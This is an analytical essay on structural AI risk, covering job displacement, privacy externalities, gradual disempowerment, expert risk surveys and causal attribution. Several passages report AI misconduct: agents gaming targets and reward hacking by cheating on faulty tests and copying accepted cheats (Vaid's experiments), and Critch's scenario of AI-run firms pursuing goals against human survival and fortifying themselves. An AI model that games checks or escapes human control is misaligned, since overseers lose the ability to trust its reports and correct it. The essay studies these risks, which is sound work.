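Some AI developers have themselves warned about job losses, so they can't claim to be unaware of the risk. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Anthropic has since published three scenarios for the US job market (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*). Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation are partners of RAISE US, which started with more than $500 million (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). They expect people to lose work and are helping to pay for retraining, while continuing to build and sell the technology.

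That doesn't necessarily make them culpable. We don't usually blame an employer for buying a better machine, even if the employer knows somebody will lose a job because of it. Plenty of people saw the harm coming, but it has no culprit because society allows the choice. Society could also ask the winners to pay. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

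### How your neighbour's data lowers the price of yours

AI can erode privacy without a leak or a theft by making it cheaper to watch people and draw conclusions about them. Surveillance that used to cost more than it brought in then becomes profitable, as with the call centre's scoring software.

Data about one person also often reveals something about others. A genetic test gives information about the customer's relatives, and an address book contains other people's phone numbers. Economists call this a data externality. *Too Much Data*, a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and three co-authors, shows that it can lower the price of everyone's data and lead people to share more than is good for them as a group.

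Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours with similar habits. An insurer that knew all about either one would gain £8, and that person would lose £10 through higher premiums and the discomfort of being watched. If the insurer could learn nothing about one from the other's data, neither would sell theirs, because the insurer would offer at most £8 and each would want at least £10.

Now suppose that AI can work out 70 per cent of what the insurer wants to know about Ann from Ben's data, and vice versa. If Ann expects Ben to sell, she will lose £7 of privacy whatever she does, and refusing protects only the other £3. So she will accept an offer of £4, and Ben will do the same if he expects her to sell. The insurer pays £8 in total for information worth £16. Ann and Ben each lose £10 and receive £4, so together they are £12 worse off, while the insurer is £8 better off.

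Ann and Ben could avoid this by trusting each other to refuse, as in the assurance problem, but the insurer can break up their agreement by offering Ben slightly more than £10, which leaves him no worse off. His data is worth £8 to the insurer for what it reveals about him and £5.60 for what it reveals about Ann, so the insurer still makes a profit. Ann loses £7 without selling anything. If AI could infer only 10 per cent about one neighbour from the other's data, none of these offers would be profitable, and both would keep their privacy.

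When thousands of similar people share their data, one person's refusal would protect almost nothing. Asking everyone for consent doesn't solve this, since each person consents only for themselves. The privacy example does less well on the single-actor test when applied to the buyer, because a single insurer or platform could decide not to draw the inferences. Some customers also gain from sharing data, such as a careful driver who may get a cheaper policy, though the insurer may then suspect that drivers who refuse have something to hide.

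### Cheaper inference and deliberate surveillance

AI has made such inferences cheaper. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments from real Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as the users' location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and using it cost roughly a hundredth of what human investigators would have cost. The models have improved a great deal since then.

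People also now tell AI assistants things they would not post online, often about their friends and families. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, published in 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of six leading American developers. All six appeared to train on their users' conversations by default. A user who asks for advice about a sister's illness therefore discloses the sister's health information too, and the sister has no way to opt out.

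This evidence supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how much privacy people have lost. Privacy has no yearly statistic comparable to the labour share. To test the prediction properly, we would need to know whether companies now learn more about people who share nothing than they used to, and whether those people pay higher prices or lose opportunities as a result.

"Harm without a culprit" describes Ben's part quite well, since he sold his own data for a fair price and may not have known what it revealed about Ann. It describes the buyer's part badly, because a company that profiles people without their consent has usually chosen to do so and may depend on those profiles for its income. Governments can be even more deliberate. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, and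 that these purchases helped to suppress later protests.

Companies respond when rules change what they can gain. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see. It initially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, where privacy law is stricter.

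## Can harm with no culprit become catastrophic?

Lost jobs and lost privacy are serious harms, but the people who suffer them can still press for different rules. Some researchers argue that ordinary competitive choices could eventually take that power away and lead to an existential catastrophe that nobody chose. Versions of this argument differ in how much they depend on AI systems going wrong.

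### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a catastrophe would come from a malicious AI system that surprises its creators. He described two alternatives. In one, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to "a slow-rolling catastrophe".

Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce burglary and judges its success by the number of burglaries people report. Preventing one burglary costs £2,000, but making the forms so tedious that one victim gives up costs only £200. With £1 million, the system could remove 500 reports by preventing burglaries or 5,000 by discouraging victims. A capable system would probably discover the cheaper method, which a weak one might never find. The official figures would then improve even though no burglaries had been prevented. If schools,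 hospitals and companies all relied on figures like these, people might struggle to find out that their lives were getting worse.

In Christiano's other scenario, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour, which expand their own influence much as successful companies or species do. These patterns could come to dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly. Since no developer would have intended them, this scenario would be an accident, although competition might explain why companies used such systems anyway.

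### The production web

The police chief could solve the burglary problem by choosing a better target. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that no participant can redirect so easily. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It also makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member.

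Critch's main story applies this to an economy:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and technology companies turn it into software that helps managers. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job.
2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. Some companies replace even their chief executives.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they no longer need anything from other companies. Critch calls them the "production web".
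4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. The companies stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Courts find it hard to identify any harm, because consumers are doing so well.
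6. People eventually realise that the companies are pursuing goals that conflict with human survival. By then the companies have fortified their facilities, and people depend on them for basic needs.
7. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer live.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. A faster version takes a year or two. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that brings a process back on course after a disturbance.

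The variants illustrate what robustness would mean, but they can't show that a real economy has it, because Critch chose how each one ends. The order of events might matter a lot. For example, a government that automated its tax office before companies automated their boards might be able to keep up with them. Step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because a company can hide its payments more easily than its mines and factories, and governments control who may use land and water.

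Critch suggests two complementary remedies. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and governments and industries could reduce the competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

### What if institutions no longer need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might lose their influence even without such a dramatic scenario. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed these things.

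Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. If AI systems could do the work, enforce the law and spread the ideas, all these limits on harm would weaken.

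Suppose a government that cares only about revenue spends £30 billion a year on schools and hospitals. This makes workers productive enough to pay an extra £50 billion in tax, so the government gains £20 billion. If AI later does most of the work, the same spending might bring in only £5 billion, and the government would gain £25 billion by stopping it. Voters could still insist on the spending, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to continue it.

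Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious solution, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. The companies would also have the money and the motive to influence the government, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A failure in one institution can therefore weaken the others that might have corrected it.

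Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. Economic growth could hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The first outcome need not lead to the second, because people with a small share of an enormous economy could live very well as long as somebody enforced their right to that share.

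### Many small harms or one decisive event?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms, which people usually discuss as ethical or social problems, can accumulate until they pass a critical threshold and cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh argues that the philosopher Toby Ord overlooks this path by reserving the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights together make a society less able to recover from the next shock.

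Suppose, as a simple model, that a society can repair 3 units of damage a year and that five AI-related problems each cause 0.5 units. The society can repair the total of 2.5 indefinitely. If each problem grows to 0.7, the total rises to 3.5, which is above the threshold of 3, and unrepaired damage builds up every year although no single problem looks alarming. Solving any one of the five would bring the total down to 2.8 and stop the decline. Once each problem causes more than 0.75, solving one is no longer enough. People may therefore have many chances to prevent an accumulating catastrophe, at least if they act early.

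*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws one such path as a flowchart, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers who then can't afford to live. Most opportunities to intervene come late in the chain, in how society adopts AI and whether it meets people's needs. Developers could make each system safer without removing the main danger on this path.

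### Are these accidents after all?

In Critch's story, the companies' software has goals that nobody intended, and these goals lead it to use up the oxygen. A sceptic can reasonably call this an accident caused by misaligned AI. An AI that faithfully served a company's shareholders would have reason to preserve the oxygen they breathe. That company could still automate as fully and trade as quickly as its rivals, so competition would not necessarily drive it out.

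But faithful AI is not enough if the harm falls partly on others. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each can gain 1 by draining a source of water. Each time one does, every company's shareholders lose 0.02. A company that drains its source comes out 0.98 ahead, whatever the others do. But if all of them do it, each gains 1 and loses 2, so all the shareholders are worse off even though every AI system advised them correctly. This is the Safe/Fast game with more players, and it shows that such harm doesn't logically require misaligned AI. It doesn't show that shareholders would let the losses grow to the point of extinction when they could agree on a limit.

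When an AI system malfunctions, structure may still be part of the cause. Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically. A false alarm then starts a war that kills everyone. The same thing happens if people read the alarm and follow standing orders to retaliate. Better detection and less distrust between the countries would each reduce the danger. Like Clarke and Whittlestone, Critch concludes that one event can be both an accident and the result of an agent-agnostic process.

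Kulveit and colleagues rely less on malfunction in their argument that people could lose influence while each AI system does what its user asked. But if the systems obey, some people remain in charge of them, and the most likely result is rule by a few owners or officials. That would be a disaster for everyone else, but it would have identifiable beneficiaries who could have chosen differently. All of humanity would lose control only if the owners also delegated so much that they could no longer understand or reverse what their systems do.

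### Would people notice and stop it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that speeds the process up but not feedback that slows it down. People who lose from a technology often resist it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so Jedlička thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

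Kulveit and colleagues would answer that resistance has relied on employers and governments needing people, a need that AI removes. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an uprising can succeed if soldiers refuse to fire. A state with automated police might also predict protests and prevent them. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, even though employers still needed plenty of workers then. The two positions are compatible if the outcome depends on timing. Resistance has its best chance while employers and governments still need people, as they do now.

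People may also notice a danger without being able to stop it. The 1,386 employees who called for a way to slow AI down had noticed, but they thought no company or country could do it alone. Jedlička doesn't find resistance reassuring in itself either, because people whose living depends on AI could end up in open conflict with those it has displaced. The expectation of very powerful AI might also cause severe disruption before anyone builds it.

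AI might help people coordinate in time. It could draft agreements that suit many parties, or detect violations. In the repeated Safe/Fast game, better detection makes restraint easier to sustain. Critch adds that some agent-agnostic processes are beneficial, and supports a proposal for a competitive market in methods of regulating AI. But an AI system that serves only one firm would advise that firm to choose Fast in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. To help with coordination, AI has to serve the parties jointly or make their promises easier to check. The parties may also need more AI to check the AI that monitors the agreement.

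### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Experiments with AI agents provide some evidence for Christiano's concern about measurable targets. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed each one's design and predictions in advance.

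Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejection gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

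Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the others did so 2 per cent of the time.

The spread of cheating depended on the participants as well as on the rules they worked under. It looks like Critch's kind of process, because most of the agents were copies of one model, and swapping one copy for another would presumably have changed little. But using a different model changed a great deal, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Individual warnings also worked well if they came before the check had accepted anything. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents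 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning.

The experiments provide less evidence about the other steps towards catastrophe. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The agents were not competing for customers or replacing anyone. The cheating also faded in some conditions. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

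There is also some evidence that competition leads companies to automate, although AI has displaced few workers so far. The idea that companies will also hand final decisions to AI because their rivals do remains largely conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this with measures such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

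Kulveit and colleagues support their claim that institutions neglect people they don't need by pointing to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the money to keep powerful groups loyal. The comparison is evidence that such neglect can happen, but not that it must. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Its government also still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so even rentier states don't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people at all.

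No past case can show whether such a loss of influence would be permanent or deadly, so that part of the argument is conjecture. The nearest thing to evidence is expert opinion about catastrophic risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

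Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. That put it level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. Experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before, and 7 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Multi-agent risks, such as collusion or chains of failures among AI systems, were not among the five most severe.

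With precautions, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent. The panel evidently thought that precautions could greatly reduce the risk from a race, which fits poorly with the idea that such processes are almost unstoppable. However, Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

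The percentages may be too high. Experts rated risks in their own fields, which may particularly worry them, and specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The threshold for catastrophe was also far below extinction, since the world economy could survive a loss of $100 billion. Forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The loss of human agency was also outside the panel's top five risks. But the question covered only the years to 2030, so the answers can neither confirm nor refute a loss of influence that might take decades.

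## Is structural risk a mechanism of its own?

One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues called the dangers of many interacting AI systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. Another suspected that they could be a key mechanism by which people lose control, because nobody could keep track of millions of AI agents. The first expert's doubt also applies to structural risk, which may not need its own name if it only makes accidents, crimes and wars more likely.

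### Does the label exclude anything?

Nearly every AI risk has some structural cause. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger finds such causes even in the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for arguing that misaligned AI would kill everyone. The developers in those stories are racing and talk themselves into cutting corners when they should know better. Kilian calls structural risk a distinct category, but he also sees structural causes behind most AI risks. If forgeries, car crashes, bioweapons and monopolies all count as structural risks, we learn almost nothing about a risk by calling it structural.

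A narrower category might contain only what is left after misuse and accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts risks by whether the main responsibility lies with a person, an AI system or the interactions within a complex system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists "Incentives, culture, etc." as the drivers of structural risks, but names a single main driver for each of its other three areas, such as an adversarial user. Its examples of structural risks include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, the loss of a sense of achievement as AI does more of our work, and the question of how to treat AI systems if they are conscious. These have little in common except that they don't fit elsewhere, so grouping them together doesn't identify a distinct mechanism.

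The better-known examples don't share a mechanism either. They work in at least four ways:

- **Changed payoffs:** Call-scoring software makes it cheaper to check staff constantly than to trust them.
- **Poorer information:** Cheap synthetic text leaves readers unsure which health warnings are genuine.
- **Shifted power:** A government that gets its revenue from automated companies needs its citizens less.
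- **Costs to outsiders:** Ben sells an insurer data that also reveals his neighbour Ann's habits.

The same technology can even weaken one of these mechanisms while strengthening another. Better submarine tracking would give a government more accurate information about its rival but could make war more likely by increasing the advantage of striking first. The mechanisms also need different remedies. Verifiable records of origin would help readers recognise a genuine health warning, but they would not help Ann, who is harmed because the insurer's information about her is accurate.

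None of this is specific to AI. Clarke and Whittlestone introduce the idea using the example of fossil fuels, and Kilian writes that all general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, have indirect effects that spread through society. Krueger expects people to recklessly deploy any technology that can do great harm to others, unless somebody regulates it.

This objection matters least. Zwetsloot and Dafoe began with railways, so they never claimed that AI was the first technology to cause harm in this way. A cause can matter for AI even if it matters just as much for coal, and older technologies have longer records to learn from. AI may still differ in degree. Kilian stresses that AI systems can learn, adapt and develop unexpected abilities, and they can take over decisions as well as physical work. Anyone who thinks these traits make a particular harm worse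 has to show how.

### Clarke's second thoughts

Sam Clarke, who wrote the post with Whittlestone, later became more sceptical. When a reader objected to the post's description of Uber's crash as an accident, Clarke partly agreed, and replied that sorting risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks mostly adds an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". In Clarke's view, things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. Clarke thought it unclear what it would mean to name each risk after the cause that "mostly" explains it, and advised taking all three into account.

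It is difficult to say how much each one contributes, for reasons that epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long known. *The causal pie model* uses an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. If any one of them is missing, there is no light, so each is 100 per cent responsible for the light, and together they add up to 500 per cent.

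The same thing happens with malice, incompetence and incentives. Suppose 100 swindlers each commit 10 frauds a year. AI makes fraud cheaper, so each now commits 50, for a total of 5,000. Stopping the swindlers would prevent all of them, or 100 per cent. Taking away the AI would prevent 4,000, or 80 per cent. Suppose also that careless banks let the payments through, and that proper checks would prevent 3,000 of the frauds, or 60 per cent. All three percentages are correct, even though they add up to 240.

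Some methods do produce shares that add up to 100 per cent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes one that gives a weight to each combination of causes. If the banks' checks worked equally well against old and new frauds, 48 per cent of the frauds in the example would depend on the swindlers, the AI and the carelessness together. But there is no obvious way to divide that 48 per cent among the three.

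Clarke's three causes are therefore a useful checklist, but they don't divide the harm into separate shares. We can instead ask how much the harm would fall if we changed one cause and left the others alone. That question has a definite answer even when the causes overlap.

### One disease with two causes

*Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) gives the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that mainly causes intellectual disability. It requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein. Nearly everyone eats such a diet, so almost all the variation in who has the disease comes from genes, and the disease looks purely genetic. Yet changing the genes is impractical for now, while changing the diet can prevent the disease. "The genes cause it" and "the diet causes it" are therefore different claims, though both are true.

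If competition puts every company in an industry under the same pressure to hurry, that pressure can't explain why one company had a fatal crash and its rival did not. An investigator who compares the two may find a careless engineer and stop there. Reducing the pressure on all the companies might still prevent more crashes than replacing the engineer.

We can make a structural claim equally specific with what may be called a fixed-motives comparison. We keep the same people, with the same motives and competence, assume that the AI works as designed, and change only what it makes possible or profitable. If harm rises, the new conditions caused the increase, even if the harm also needed somebody's greed or carelessness.

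For the call centre, the answer is yes, because the software changed only the cost of checking calls and the staff were worse off. The comparison can also produce a no, which answers the complaint that structural explanations rule nothing out. The answer is probably no for most of Nvidia's lead in chips and for the start of China's intrusions into American infrastructure networks, because both came before the AI that might have explained them.

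A psychological experiment by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, comes close to making this comparison directly. Participants instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating earned more money. They requested more cheating when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. They presumably wanted the money just as much in either case, but less explicit instructions made dishonesty easier. The experiment therefore supports a structural claim, although the cheating was also misuse because the people who requested it are still to blame.

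With AI agents, researchers can keep the participants the same and change only how they interact. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a study in which changing only the order in which agents interacted, with identical models and prompts, could substantially alter their joint decisions. This shows that the arrangement matters, though a different decision need not be a worse one. The paper also reports a study that bears more closely on harm, in which researchers built organisations of several agents from models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. These organisations achieved business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria.

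For past events, such as the outbreak of war in 1914, investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened under different conditions. That is hard, but historians at least know what they disagree about.

### What the comparison leaves out

The fixed-motives comparison covers only AI's effect on structure. Uber's crash is an example of structure's effect on AI, so it needs a comparison that keeps both the motives and the technology the same and changes only the pressure. We would ask whether the same engineers and managers, with the same car, would have taken fewer risks if nobody had feared that the chief executive would close the unit.

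A technology can also change what people want. Kilian discusses the belief that social media algorithms gradually alter users' preferences to make them more predictable. If we held preferences fixed, we would miss this effect, so it is better to start with the same motives and let them change if the technology changes them.

Firms can also act on mistaken beliefs about their payoffs, so the comparison should include what a technology appears to make profitable.

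Changes in incentives may also reduce harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that their perspective could help researchers look for benefits from AI as well as risks. For example, if AI made treaty violations easier to detect, governments might find it worthwhile to sign a treaty even if they trusted each other no more than before.

### Two faults in the single-actor test

The single-actor test cannot reliably identify structural risk, because it makes mistakes in both directions.

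It counts crimes as structural whenever the criminals are easy to replace. According to the National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014), studies have consistently found that new recruits quickly replace arrested drug dealers. In the mid-1990s, police made 94 drug arrests in three months at one Milwaukee street corner, and the drug market there continued to thrive. In *The Replacements*, Torres, D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2021) found that when the rate of imprisonment for drug crimes rose by one unit, the odds that a first-time offender would be prosecuted for selling drugs rose by 15 per cent. They interpret this as evidence that imprisoning established dealers makes room for new ones. But the figure is based on prosecutions, which may also rise because police look harder for dealers in places that imprison more of them.

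Drug dealing passes the single-actor test, because replacing one dealer with another changes little. Yet each dealer knowingly breaks the law, and a harm can pass the test even if no technology contributed to it. Poverty and demand for drugs may well be structural causes of the trade, but the fact that dealers are replaceable isn't enough to show that.

The opposite mistake occurs when one actor happens to be decisive. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* compares an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Changing one vote would not affect the result of the first election, but changing any of the six winning votes would reverse the second.

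Suppose eleven banks are under the same pressure to use a fast but poorly tested trading program, and the market will crash if at least six of them use it. If all eleven use it, no bank could have prevented the crash alone, so the crash is structural under the single-actor test. If exactly six use it, any one of those six could have prevented the crash, so it isn't structural under the test, even though the pressure on the banks was the same in both cases.

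Chockler and Halpern replace this all-or-nothing result with a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before one person's choice becomes decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, so each voter's degree of responsibility is one sixth. In the 6–5 election, it is 1 for each of the six who voted for the winner. Applying the formula to the banks removes the sudden jump between structural and not structural. It still doesn't explain why the banks used the program, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions out of their definition.

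The single-actor test is still useful for deciding whether a regulator can start with one actor or needs a rule that covers everyone.

### Four cases under both tests

In each of these invented cases, the AI works as designed.

| Case | Structural by the single-actor test? | Does harm rise in the fixed-motives comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| AI route planning lets ten rival courier firms promise faster deliveries. Each matches the others' promises, and more riders crash. | Yes | Yes |
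| Telephone swindlers replace their hired callers with AI voices and deceive as many people as before. When police arrest one swindler, another takes over. | Yes | No |
| AI reduces the paperwork for sending patients home, so a town's only hospital now saves money by discharging them a day early. More of them fall ill again. | No | Yes |
| Someone who has long wanted to poison a reservoir gets the missing instructions from an AI system. | No | Yes |

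The courier firms are the standard case and pass both tests. The swindlers pass the single-actor test only because others are ready to replace them. AI has lowered their costs but has not changed the harm they do, at least until the lower costs attract more swindlers.

The hospital could solve its problem alone by keeping patients for the extra day, so the case fails the single-actor test. But its managers were just as keen to save money before AI made early discharge worthwhile. They may also be to blame if they know that patients are falling ill again, but the fixed-motives comparison does not settle that question.

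The poisoner is the most awkward case for the comparison. Hardly anyone would call a deliberate poisoning a structural risk, yet AI increased the danger without changing what the poisoner wanted. The comparison identifies the cause correctly but doesn't separate structural risk from misuse. Requiring that nobody intends the harm would exclude the poisoner, but it would also exclude part of the loss of trust caused by synthetic text, and Clarke and Whittlestone wanted to keep cases in which malice and incentives work together.

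### What is distinct about structural risk?

The case for treating structural risk as a separate category is weak. A broad definition covers nearly every AI risk, and a narrow one groups harms that have little in common. Either can still be convenient. DeepMind's researchers, for instance, used their definition to mark problems that a developer can't solve alone, whether or not those problems share a cause.

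The case for a single mechanism is also weak, because the examples work in at least four different ways, all familiar to economists and political scientists.

Structural risk still involves a distinct causal question, which is what the same people, no worse and no less careful than before, will do once AI changes their options. Analysts of misuse and accidents don't have to ask this. They ask what would happen if a particular person or system behaved differently. For the courier firms, the structural question leads to a possible speed limit for the whole industry, which an investigator looking only for a reckless rider could easily miss.

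To answer the question, an analyst has to name the mechanism and the people it affects. For example, evidence could count against the claim that better missile tracking would lead an otherwise cautious government to strike earlier in a crisis, whereas the claim that AI poses a structural risk of nuclear war is too vague to check.
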